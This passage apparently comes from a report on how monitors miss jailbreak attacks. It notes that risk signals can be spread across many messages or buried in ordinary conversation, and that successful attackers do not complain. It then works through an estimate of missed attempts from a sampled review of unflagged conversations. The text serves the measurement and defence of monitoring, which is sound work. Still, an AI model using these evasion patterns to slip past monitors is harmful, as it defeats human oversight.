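Monitors also fail to flag some attacks in the conversations they check. OpenAI says in a later post that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, looks for a model's failures by examining how users respond to it. This works well when the user is unhappy with the reply, but an attacker who has just got a forbidden answer has no reason to complain.

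A company can estimate how many jailbreak attempts its monitor misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose the monitor flags 20,000 of 100 million conversations, and reviewers confirm that 8,000 of those are jailbreak attempts. The reviewers then read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find two more attempts, which suggests that the monitor missed about 20,000 in all. The best estimate of the total is therefore 28,000 attempts, or 0.028% of conversations, whereas a company that published only its confirmed flags would report 0.008%. But the Wilson interval for two in 10,000 runs from about 5,500 to 73,000 missed attempts, so nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from the unflagged conversations.
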